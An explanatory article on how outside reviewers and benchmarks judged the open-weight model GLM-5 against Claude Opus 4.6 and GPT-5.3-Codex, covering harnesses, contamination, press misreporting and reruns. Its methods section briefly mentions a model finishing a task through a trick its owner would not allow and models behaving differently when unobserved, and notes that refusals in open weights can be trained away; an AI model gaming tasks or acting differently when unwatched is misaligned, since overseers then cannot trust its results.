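# How Western commentators and independent evaluators judged GLM-5

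## GLM-5, its two rivals and the people who judged it

GLM-5 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code by predicting one fragment after another. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on 11 February 2026 and let anyone download it for free. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Both American companies' models were meant for much the same work as GLM-5, mostly programming and other long jobs at a computer. Customers can't download either model and instead pay to use it on servers that the company or its partners run. The obvious question for reviewers outside China was therefore how close the free model came to the two paid ones, and the methods they used to answer it differ a good deal in what they can show.

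### The company behind the model

A group of researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019. It called itself Zhipu AI abroad until July 2025, and news agencies were still using the old name when GLM-5 came out. GLM, the name of the company's model family, stands for General Language Model.

Investors count the company among China's "six tigers", start-ups that compete in generative AI with giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance. It was the first of the six to go public, and according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) it raised US$558 million when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it made a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, when it spent 1.6 billion on research and development. GLM-5 appeared five weeks after the listing. The machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne noted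 in *GLM-5* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the shares rose 34% that day. A newly listed, loss-making company has every reason to present its model favourably, as do Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes outside tests more valuable.

Z.ai also works under American sanctions. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the company and several affiliates to the Entity List, its list of restricted trading partners (Federal Register, 2025). BusinessWorld reported that the department did so on the grounds that the company's research advanced China's military modernization, and that listed companies can receive American goods and technology only under a licence, which the department generally refuses. The restrictions cover advanced Nvidia chips. Reuters, citing the company's statement, reported the use of Chinese chips from Huawei and others for inference (running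 the finished model). Labonne repeated a stronger claim, that Z.ai had also trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, but noted that the company had not confirmed it.

### What Z.ai released

*GLM-5* (2026), the GLM-5 Team's technical report, gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. That is about twice as many as GLM-4.5 had the previous summer. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of parallel blocks called experts, of which it has 256. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a small routing component picks a few experts. The computation per token therefore depends only on the 40 billion parameters in use, but the machine must hold all 744 billion in memory.

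GLM-5 needs too much memory to run on ordinary computers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5*, gave the download size as 1.51 terabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. Labonne estimated that even a compressed version needs at least eight Nvidia H200 processors, and that 99% of users would access the model through somebody else's servers. Most of the people who judged it also used it that way. Willison, for instance, used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models.

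GLM-5 reads and writes only text, so it cannot take tests that require interpreting images. These include a benchmark on which OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the model operates a desktop computer by sight. GLM-5's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, is about 200,000 tokens, while Anthropic offered a window of one million tokens for Opus 4.6 as a trial feature. To reduce the computation that long inputs require, Z.ai used a technique from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, in which the model attends only to the parts of the input that seem relevant. The GLM-5 Team reports that this cuts computation for the attention step by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

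Unlike both rivals, GLM-5 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and modify them. Z.ai published them under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence that allows commercial use. Reuters and Caixin Global both call the model "open-source", which slightly overstates its openness. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, lists the training data among the things Z.ai did not disclose, so outsiders can run and modify GLM-5 but could not rebuild it from scratch. Open weights also let testers keep studying the same model, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic can withdraw Opus 4.6, and Dubach (2026) reports that it has given 5 February 2027 as the earliest date for doing so.

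Customers who do not want to run GLM-5 themselves can pay to use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Z.ai's price list, *Pricing*, has GLM-5 at $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6, and $10 and $37.50 when a single request exceeded 200,000 tokens. A programming job that uses a million input tokens, in requests below that limit, and produces 100,000 output tokens would cost $1.32 with GLM-5 and $7.50 with Opus 4.6. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they may well not. GLM-5's price advantage would shrink if it gave longer answers or needed more attempts than Opus 4.6.

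### Six days apart

Anthropic and OpenAI released their models on the same day, Thursday 5 February. Z.ai followed on Wednesday the 11th, according to Reuters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, says the page for the weights appeared on Hugging Face that day. Caixin Global dates the official release to the 12th. All three models came out within seven days of each other, though not in the same calendar week.

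The gap was small, but it affected Z.ai's own table of results, which compares GLM-5 with the previous generation of American models (Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) and leaves out the two released six days earlier. Before the official release, some users had unknowingly tried GLM-5 in an anonymous trial under the name "Pony Alpha".

GPT-5.3-Codex was also hard to judge because hardly anybody could test it properly at first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) offered the model to subscribers of paid ChatGPT plans, but only inside Codex, the company's product for programming with AI, which comes as an app, a command-line tool, a code editor extension and a website. It said API access would come "soon". Four days later, on 9 February, GitHub (2026) began a gradual rollout in Copilot, its own programming assistant. Neither product suited people who run benchmarks, who want to send a model thousands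 of requests from their own software. API access began on 24 February, thirteen days after GLM-5 came out, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* (2026) that the best-known voting site could not include the model because it lacked API access. Early comparisons, such as *GLM-5 Scales Up*, tend to set GLM-5 beside Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-5.2, and there is less direct evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

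Z.ai followed GLM-5 with GLM-5.1 in the spring of 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic now treats Opus 4.6 as a legacy model. SemiAnalysis describes GLM-5.1 as a follow-up on the same architecture, but Z.ai trained it further and advertised it as much stronger at coding. A test of GLM-5.1 or a later version is therefore poor evidence of what GLM-5 could do in February.

### How people test a model

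The most common tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CyberGym, which both Anthropic and Z.ai have used, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must find known security flaws in open-source software, and the score is the share of tasks it solves. Older benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with one right answer, but the ones that matter for GLM-5 more often consist of agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, to fix a bug in a large program, a model has to search the files, change something, run the program and look at what broke.

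A bare language model can do none of that, because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. A harness can be very simple. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). The loop that kept each copy going, which Mowshowitz reprints, is a few lines long and starts a new session when the last one ends. But Carlini had also written an elaborate set of tests to keep the copies on course, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked how much of the work was in those tests, which is a fair question about nearly any agentic result.

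The harness and its settings can change a score, too. On GLM-5's model card, the page that accompanies the download, Z.ai reports results for one benchmark of command-line work in two harnesses. In Terminus 2, Z.ai gave the model two hours per task and capped each reply at 8,192 tokens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it removed the time limit and allowed 65,536 tokens per reply. A score on an agentic benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and two testers can publish different numbers for the same model without either having made a mistake.

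A score also doesn't show how the model reached its result. To see that, a reader needs the trace, which is the record of the model's reasoning, messages and actions during a task. Two models may finish a job equally well even though one worked carefully and the other used a trick its owner would never have allowed. Only someone who reads the traces will notice the difference, and few people do because reading them is slow.

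Two suspicions often arise when a new model scores well. One is benchmark-targeted training, or "benchmaxxing" in the commentators' slang, which raises scores on known tests more than ability elsewhere. It need not involve cheating. A developer who trains a model on thousands of problems resembling those in a famous benchmark will get a better score and perhaps a somewhat better model, but outsiders cannot tell from the score how much the model itself has improved. The natural way to check is to use tests the developer has never seen.

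The other suspicion is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is ordinary, and the GLM-5 Team reports using a form of it within its own training so that the model would keep in later stages what it had learned in earlier ones. It becomes an accusation when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. It also makes a good score harder to interpret in that case, because a copy may match the original on familiar tasks but do worse on unfamiliar ones.

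The judges looked at safeguards as well as ability. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some of them into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and run others on their own servers. Anthropic developed six new detectors for harmful cybersecurity responses to go with Opus 4.6. OpenAI may automatically send risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, so a tester who gives the newer model hacking tasks may partly be measuring the older one. GLM-5 has open weights, so people can download it and run it without any filters Z.ai puts on its own service. Someone with the weights and some skill can also train the refusals away.

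Developers usually describe such measures in a system card, a published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as the model, and Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6. System cards are easily confused with "model cards", which on Hugging Face can be little more than a description with instructions for use. Outsiders read a system card knowing that the developer is describing its own product.

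### Who did the judging

Benchmark companies run the same tests on each new model and publish a ranking. Artificial Analysis is the one mentioned most in the reception of GLM-5. Voting sites such as LMArena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, show visitors two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Simulation builders put a model into an invented situation and let it run. The company Andon Labs, for example, has a model manage a vending-machine business for a simulated year, then checks the bank balance.

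Newsletter writers and bloggers try a model themselves or gather the impressions of people who have. Mowshowitz mostly does the latter. He prints all kinds of reactions he receives until there are too many, then tries to choose a representative mix. He also says that before February he was already using Claude for "essentially everything interesting". He liked it, so he needed a reason to switch to any new model.

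Safety testers at companies, universities and nonprofits examine whether a model will help with harmful tasks and how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching. Government institutes, mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, measure abilities that governments worry about, such as breaking into computer networks.

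## Z.ai's own figures and how the press relayed them

Z.ai published eighteen rows of results on GLM-5's model card, comparing the model with its own GLM-4.7, two other Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) and three American ones (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). In its technical report, Z.ai summarized eight of the tests by calling GLM-5 comparable to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and better than Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders then set out to check that claim, which most early coverage supported with a single number, GLM-5's score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

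### The coding score

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub, the site where programmers share and maintain code. The model gets the issue's text and a copy of the project from before anyone fixed the problem. It searches and edits the code, and then the harness runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the original programmers' fix and must now pass. Others passed both before and after it, and check that the model has not broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

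GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so GLM-5 solved 389, about 15 fewer than Opus 4.5 and 8 more than Gemini 3 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the tasks come from just 12 open-source projects, all written in Python.

Gaps this small are sensitive to the setup. Z.ai ran GLM-5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with instructions tailored to the model. When Anthropic similarly instructed Opus 4.6 to use its tools heavily and write its own tests first, the score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%, a difference of only three tasks. Tailored instructions therefore probably account for little of GLM-5's score, but they could affect a close ranking.

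Contamination is a bigger problem. The test's issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have come across the answers in its training data. OpenAI, which created the Verified version of the test in August 2024, abandoned it twelve days after GLM-5 came out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed". The problem isn't specific to GLM-5, since the American models had the same opportunity to memorise answers. But the risk of contamination makes GLM-5's 77.8% weak evidence of how well it handles a bug nobody has fixed yet.

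Z.ai knew that benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data. Its technical report also includes results from SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new GitHub issues to make this less likely. On the January 2026 tasks, GLM-5 solved 42.1%, close to Opus 4.5 at 43.8% but behind Gemini 3 Pro at 46.7% and GPT-5.2 at 51.7%. The older GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, so GLM-5's lead over it shrank from four points on SWE-bench Verified to less than one, which is within the margin of error. Z.ai concluded that GLM-5 generalises effectively to new problems. Its closeness to Opus 4.5 supports that, but the comparison with GLM-4.7 is much less favourable, and GLM-5 loses the lead it had over Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified.

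### Web search, with and without help

GLM-5's best result against the American models was on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Z.ai reported 75.9%, against 67.8% for Opus 4.5 and 65.8% for GPT-5.2. All three scores are "with context management", which is an important qualification.

A model that searches for a long time fills its context window with old search results and web pages. Z.ai found that accuracy fell substantially once the text passed about 100,000 tokens. Context management is a rule in the harness for discarding some of that material. According to the technical report, GLM-5 scored 55.3% when the harness discarded nothing and 62.0% when it kept only the results of the latest five rounds of searching and reading. The score reached 75.9% when Z.ai added a second rule, under which the harness deleted the whole search history whenever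 the text passed 32,000 tokens and the model started again with a clean window.

GLM-5 gained more than 20 points on the same questions because of changes to the software around it. This is legitimate, and a customer could build the same harness. But Opus 4.5 gained even more, going from 37.0% to 67.8% in Z.ai's table, so GLM-5 leads by 25 points in the row without context management and by 8 in the row with it. The "without" label is slightly wrong, because GLM-5's 62.0% in that row already includes the five-round rule.

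It is also unclear whether all the models were tested with the same rules. According to the model card, GLM-5 used the same delete-everything rule as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but the technical report attributes the 75.9% to a combination of both rules, which it says works better. Kimi K2.5 was only one point behind, so this difference could decide which open-weight model came first.

### The in-house test

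Z.ai also built its own test, CC-Bench-V2, to better reflect real programming work. In one part, the model builds complete websites and web apps. The harness first checks that each project builds and runs. An AI judge (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, working inside Claude Code) then clicks through it and marks each checklist item as passed or failed. Z.ai compared the judge with human experts on 130 items and found they agreed on 94%. Most disagreements were about looks rather than function.

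GLM-5 passed a larger share of individual checklist items than Opus 4.5 in React, a common toolkit for building web pages (71.0% against 70.7%), and in Vue, a rival toolkit (77.1% against 74.3%). But when Z.ai counted only projects that passed every item, GLM-5 fell behind, with 34.6% against 39.7% in React, 32.7% against 46.9% in Vue, and 38.9% against 52.2% for plain HTML pages.

Labonne's post obscures the difference between checklist items and complete projects. It credits GLM-5 with 74.8% "end-to-end correctness" on this suite, but that number is exactly the average of GLM-5's three checklist-item rates. Readers would surely take "end-to-end" to mean complete projects, for which GLM-5 averages 35.4%.

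The rest of the suite is consistent with this. On 85 server-side coding tasks, where a change had to pass all of its tests, GLM-5 solved 25.8% and Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. GLM-5 was a point better at locating the right file in a very large project. On chains of tasks, where each change builds on the one before, GLM-5 scored 52.3% and Opus 4.5 scored 61.6%. Z.ai explains that a poor edit early in a chain can quietly break later steps, and calls the remaining gap "significant". Publishing this weakness makes Z.ai's other results from the suite more believable, though outsiders still have to take an internal test on trust.

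### The missing rivals

Every comparison so far is with Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quickly noticed that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were missing. One argued that Z.ai had had enough time to rerun the tests and had deliberately left those models out, hoping readers would not notice. Others replied that nobody reruns some twenty benchmarks and redoes the charts in five or six days, and that some tests were impossible because GPT-5.3-Codex had no API. A few thought the complaint missed the point, since people had been happily working with Opus 4.5 a week earlier and a free model of that quality would be remarkable anyway.

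The reply is good for GPT-5.3-Codex. Z.ai could not have run the model in its own harnesses before 24 February, when API access began. It also could not have copied a figure into the widely quoted SWE-bench Verified row, because OpenAI reported the new model's score on SWE-Bench Pro instead. But it could have quoted OpenAI's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with a note about the different setup.

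The reply is weak for Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the model available through its API on the day of release and published a long list of scores with it. Z.ai's SWE-bench Verified scores for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, so Z.ai most likely took them from published results and could have quickly added a column for Opus 4.6. Haste also can't explain why the technical report's main table omits Opus 4.6, since the table includes ratings that Z.ai recorded on 15 February, ten days after the model came out. Opus 4.6 does appear in the report's SWE-rebench table, where it leads with 52.9%.

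The table below adds the missing scores for tests that both sides ran. All figures are percentages, and a dash means OpenAI's release page has no score for that test.

| Test | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Opus 4.5 (Z.ai) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 80.9 | 80.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (nine programming languages) | 73.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 | – |
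| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| CyberGym | 43.2 | 50.6 | 66.6 | – |
| BrowseComp, with context management | 75.9 | 67.8 | about 84 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 91.3 | – |

Leaving out Opus 4.6 made no difference on SWE-bench Verified, the headline test, because it scored the same as Opus 4.5. On other tests, the omission made GLM-5 look stronger. Against Opus 4.6, GLM-5's deficit grows from three points to nine on Terminal-Bench and from seven to 23 on CyberGym, and its lead on BrowseComp becomes a deficit of about eight points. Opus 4.6 also beat Opus 4.5 by nine points on the fresh issues in SWE-rebench, which suggests that their tie on SWE-bench Verified is misleading and that the test had probably stopped registering differences between the best models.

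These rows mix different setups, so only the large gaps deserve much weight. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 use up to ten million tokens per question, with the harness summarising older material. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic kept to the benchmark's time limits while Z.ai allowed two hours per task, which if anything favoured GLM-5. Z.ai also lists a higher score of about 61% on a version of Terminal-Bench whose ambiguous instructions it had corrected, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not report results on that version.

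The harness probably raised the 77.3% score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex. When Anthropic tested the older GPT-5.2-Codex on the same benchmark, the model scored 57.5% in the neutral Terminus-2 harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness. OpenAI reported 64.0% for that model, which suggests that the company tests in Codex. If Codex also adds seven points to GPT-5.3-Codex's score, the model would still be about 14 points ahead of GLM-5 without them.

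### A score under the wrong name

VentureBeat (2026), citing Z.ai's own materials, reported that GLM-5's 77.8% was "approaching Claude Opus 4.6 (80.9)". Z.ai's table does not include Opus 4.6 and lists 80.9 as the score of Opus 4.5. Reuters, working from the company's press release on the same day, also named Opus 4.5 as the model that GLM-5 approached in coding. The mistake therefore seems to be VentureBeat's, not Z.ai's.

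The error barely changes the number, since Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, but it would lead a reader to think that Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with Anthropic's newest model and come within about three points. The same article compares GLM-5's price with that of Opus 4.6, so it looks as if both comparisons involve the same two models.

Labonne's post lists the 80.9% under the right name and notes that the two newest rivals are missing. But it gives GPT-5.2's score as 75.4% instead of the 80.0% in Z.ai's table, and so reports that GLM-5 beat GPT-5.2 on this test. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5 lost by two points. This mistake is arguably worse than VentureBeat's because it reverses a result.

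### The Huawei claim

Labonne attributes to Reuters the report that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software and without depending on Nvidia. The Reuters story of 11 February doesn't mention MindSpore or Nvidia. It mentions the Ascend chip in one awkward sentence, according to which Z.ai's model "was developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference".

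Two Hacker News commenters read that sentence differently. erwald took it to be only about running the finished model. cherryteastain thought "for inference" described what the chips were originally made for, and that Z.ai had now used them for training too. cherryteastain's reading had some basis, because nobody develops a model by running it, and Z.ai had announced a month earlier that it had trained a different model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips.

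Other accounts of the company's announcement support erwald's view. Caixin Global writes of "deep inference adaptation" to chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The technical report's chapter on Chinese hardware is about deployment. It describes how Z.ai compressed the model to fit on a single Huawei server and rewrote parts of the software to run faster there. Digital Applied, a company blog, pointed out that Z.ai had made no training claim for GLM-5 like the one it made for GLM-Image.

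That silence is some evidence against the story, but it does not settle which chips Z.ai used. A company under American sanctions and newly listed in Hong Kong would have had strong reason to announce that it had trained its largest model without Nvidia chips, as it had just done for a smaller one. Labonne writes that Z.ai had not confirmed the claim, but ends the post by treating it as if it were confirmed, praising GLM-5 for achieving its results "on domestic Chinese hardware".

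## Benchmarks run by outsiders

Outside testers began publishing results on the day GLM-5 came out. The most quoted number came from the benchmark company Artificial Analysis, which gave GLM-5 a score of 50 on its Intelligence Index in *GLM-5: Everything You Need to Know* (2026). No open-weight model had scored that high before. Z.ai then included the result in its own technical report.

### One score from ten tests

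The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had introduced version 4.0 in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that it dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. According to The Decoder, the best models scored about 50 on the new version and 73 on the old one. Scores are therefore comparable only within a version.

Version 4.0 has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

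| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support for a phone company) |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), SciCode (code for scientific problems) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (research-level physics) |
| General | AA-LCR (long documents), IFBench (following precise instructions), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) |

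GLM-5 scored 50, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and GPT-5.2 at 51, but ahead of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 at 47. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-4.7, had scored 42. In January, Opus 4.5 had scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. These results support Z.ai's own summary of how GLM-5 compared with the older American models. Z.ai's main table did not include the higher-scoring Opus 4.6.

*GLM-5 Scales Up* concluded that GLM-5 "nearly matches" Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. That is reasonable for GPT-5.2, but GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by three points, the same margin by which it led Kimi K2.5. The article treats the lead over Kimi K2.5 as news, so it is inconsistent to treat the equal gap to Opus 4.6 as negligible.

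GLM-5 did best in the agent category. Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on a separate Agentic Index, the third-highest score of any model, and only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat it on GDPval-AA. It got 98% on τ²-Bench Telecom, just short of the 98.2% record, but it also got 97% without reasoning first, so the test was probably too easy to separate good models. If the Agentic Index is the agent category's score, GLM-5 must have averaged about 46 in the other three categories.

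Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was strong in some of those other tests. A few days before GLM-5's release, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model ranked first in command-line coding and physics research problems, as well as in office work. Artificial Analysis did not report that GLM-5 had overtaken Opus 4.6 in any of the three.

The score of 50 also applies only to GLM-5 with reasoning turned on, when the model writes out its thinking before it answers. With reasoning off, it scored 40.6, according to Dataconomy's *GLM-5 (Non-reasoning)* (2026). Dataconomy credits all the data on that page to Artificial Analysis, but its list of individual scores includes the 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the 75.9% on BrowseComp that Z.ai reported. Someone who used the list to compare GLM-5 with Opus 4.6 would be mixing independent tests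 of GLM-5 without reasoning with the developer's own results.

### Did GLM-5 make things up less often?

GLM-5 scored −1 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that lets a model decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. For example, a model that gets 25% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declines the rest, would also score −1.

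Artificial Analysis calculates two other figures from the same answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, 25% in the example. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In the example, that is 26 out of 75, or about 35%.

A model can do well on one of the three figures and badly on another. If it replied "I don't know" to every question, it would have a hallucination rate of 0%, an accuracy of 0% and a score of 0, one point higher than GLM-5's. A model that always answered and was right 49.5% of the time would have a hallucination rate of 100% and the same score as GLM-5, −1.

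VentureBeat cited GLM-5's score of −1 to claim that the model "now leads the entire AI industry" in knowledge reliability. Artificial Analysis had claimed only that GLM-5 had the lowest level of hallucination among the models it had tested. VentureBeat was right about the hallucination rate, but GLM-5 did not lead on the score it quoted. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was already out, has a score of 11 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)*. Artificial Analysis published that comparison months later and may have changed some questions in the meantime, but a gap of 12 points is large.

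GLM-5 did not lead on accuracy either, and it even seems to have slipped slightly from GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 had scored −36, with a hallucination rate 56 percentage points higher than GLM-5's. If GLM-5's answers divided up as in the example, GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was about 91%, and it would have needed to get about 29% of the questions right and 65% wrong to score −36. That would make GLM-4.7 more accurate than GLM-5, as would every other split that fits the published figures.

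GLM-5's 35-point improvement therefore came from declining to answer questions that GLM-4.7 would have got wrong, and does not mean that GLM-5 could answer more questions correctly. Declining still benefits users, since a confident wrong answer can do more damage than no answer.

### The late score for GPT-5.3-Codex

Artificial Analysis had not finished testing GPT-5.3-Codex when GLM-5 came out, so the first comparisons with GLM-5 used the older GPT-5.2 instead. The Decoder expected GPT-5.3-Codex to pull ahead in coding once its results were in. No like-for-like comparison of all three models seems to have existed in mid-February.

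Artificial Analysis had scored GPT-5.3-Codex by about March, after OpenAI opened API access. Design for Online's *OpenAI*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis's data, lists the score as 53.6, slightly above Opus 4.6 and nearly four points above GLM-5. On the Agentic Index, GLM-5's best category, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 69.5 to GLM-5's 63.

### Rerunning SWE-bench Verified

Two groups repeated the coding test behind Z.ai's headline figure of 77.8%. Both used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model's only tool is a command line. Using one harness for every model removes the advantage of tailored instructions, but no model gets the setup that suits it best.

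The first group was the team that maintains SWE-bench, whose results Willison (2026) reported on 19 February in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. GLM-5 solved 72.8% of the tasks, the same as GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 solved 75.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex was missing, and Willison suggested this was perhaps because it was not yet in the API. GLM-5 scored 5.0 points lower than Z.ai had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 5.2 points lower than Anthropic had reported. On this evidence, Z.ai did not overstate its model's performance any more than Anthropic did.

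The second was Vals AI, a company that tests models on legal, financial and programming work. Its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page reports that Opus 4.6 solved 78.2% of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 78.0% and GLM-5 71.4%. GLM-5's score is close to the one the SWE-bench team reported, but the model trails Opus 4.6 by nearly seven points instead of three, or 34 tasks out of 500 instead of 14. Different settings may account for some of this. Vals AI tested Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, while the SWE-bench team's chart labels GLM-5 and most other leading models "high reasoning" but has no such label for Opus 4.6.

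Vals AI also breaks the results down by how long a task would take a person.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GLM-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 36% | 43% | 55% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by six or seven points in each of the first three groups. It trailed GPT-5.3-Codex by much more on the tasks of one to four hours, which matters because Z.ai promoted GLM-5 for long engineering jobs. But there are only 42 such tasks, and the gap amounts to eight of them.

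LayerLens' *GLM-5 Benchmark Review* reached a harsher verdict on much weaker grounds. LayerLens, which sells model evaluations, found that GLM-5 solved 53.33% of SWE-bench Lite and placed it well below the best models. It based this on Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.8% on SWE-bench Pro, so it was comparing results from three different sets of tasks. It also gave GLM-5 10.37% on Humanity's Last Exam, but 215 prompts failed during that run, which makes it a poor measure of the model.

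### Tests that are harder to train for

SWE-bench Verified has the same contamination problem whoever runs it, but SWE-rebench largely avoids it by using newly collected GitHub issues. GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the January SWE-rebench tasks. Z.ai gave Opus 4.6's score as 52.9%, but according to AI-Radar (2026), that was its score inside Anthropic's Claude Code, and the model itself solved 51.7%. GLM-5 was about ten points behind either score.

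GLM-5 nearly closed the gap with Opus 4.6 on the February tasks, solving 62.8% to Opus 4.6's 65.3% (SWE-rebench, 2026). It beat GPT-5.3-Codex, which the organisers added on 20 March and which solved 58.2% at its ordinary setting and 58.6% at its highest reasoning setting. This is one of the few outside tests that include all three models.

The organisers changed the rules between January and February. They removed worked examples from the instructions, lifted a limit of 80 steps per task, and for some tasks began telling the model the names of the functions that the hidden tests would call. Opus 4.6 gained about 14 points over that period, GLM-4.7 gained 17 and GLM-5 gained 21. The step limit may have been holding Z.ai's models back. Months earlier, the organisers had noticed that GLM-4.6 reached it about twice as often as GLM-4.5. But the tasks changed at the same time as the rules, so it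 is impossible to separate their effects.

SWE-rebench had only 57 tasks in February, so each was worth 1.75 points. GLM-5 finished less than two tasks behind Opus 4.6 and between two and three ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The published margins of error for these models are around one point, but they only reflect how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. They don't account for which tasks were chosen that month, and a different set could easily reverse the order.

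Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 differed mostly in consistency. Each model attempted all 57 tasks five times and solved 40 of them at least once. Opus 4.6 solved 34 on all five attempts, and GLM-5 solved 30.

If Z.ai had trained GLM-5 mainly to do well on famous tests, as some suspected, the model should have trailed Opus 4.6 by more on issues it could not have seen. It did in January, when the gap was about ten points, compared with three in the developers' own figures for SWE-bench Verified, but not in February. The February result probably deserves more weight because that month's rules seem fairer to models that work in many small steps, though two small batches of tasks aren't enough to settle the question.

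Vals AI guards against training on the test differently, by keeping some of its questions private. In its notes on GLM-5 from the first two days, it wrote favourably about the model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it came seventh overall and beat Kimi K2.5 by nine points, and on Finance Agent, where it came eleventh. On two private benchmarks, CaseLaw and TaxEval, GLM-5 came only 50th and 48th. Its best current ranking at Vals AI is 42nd of 151, on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks.

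Benchmark-targeted training could explain why GLM-5 did better on public legal questions than on private ones, but so could a weakness in case law, which is only one part of what LegalBench covers. The rankings are also months apart, and Vals AI has tested many more models since February. The gap justifies some caution about GLM-5's public scores, but it is far from proving that the model was trained to do well on benchmarks.

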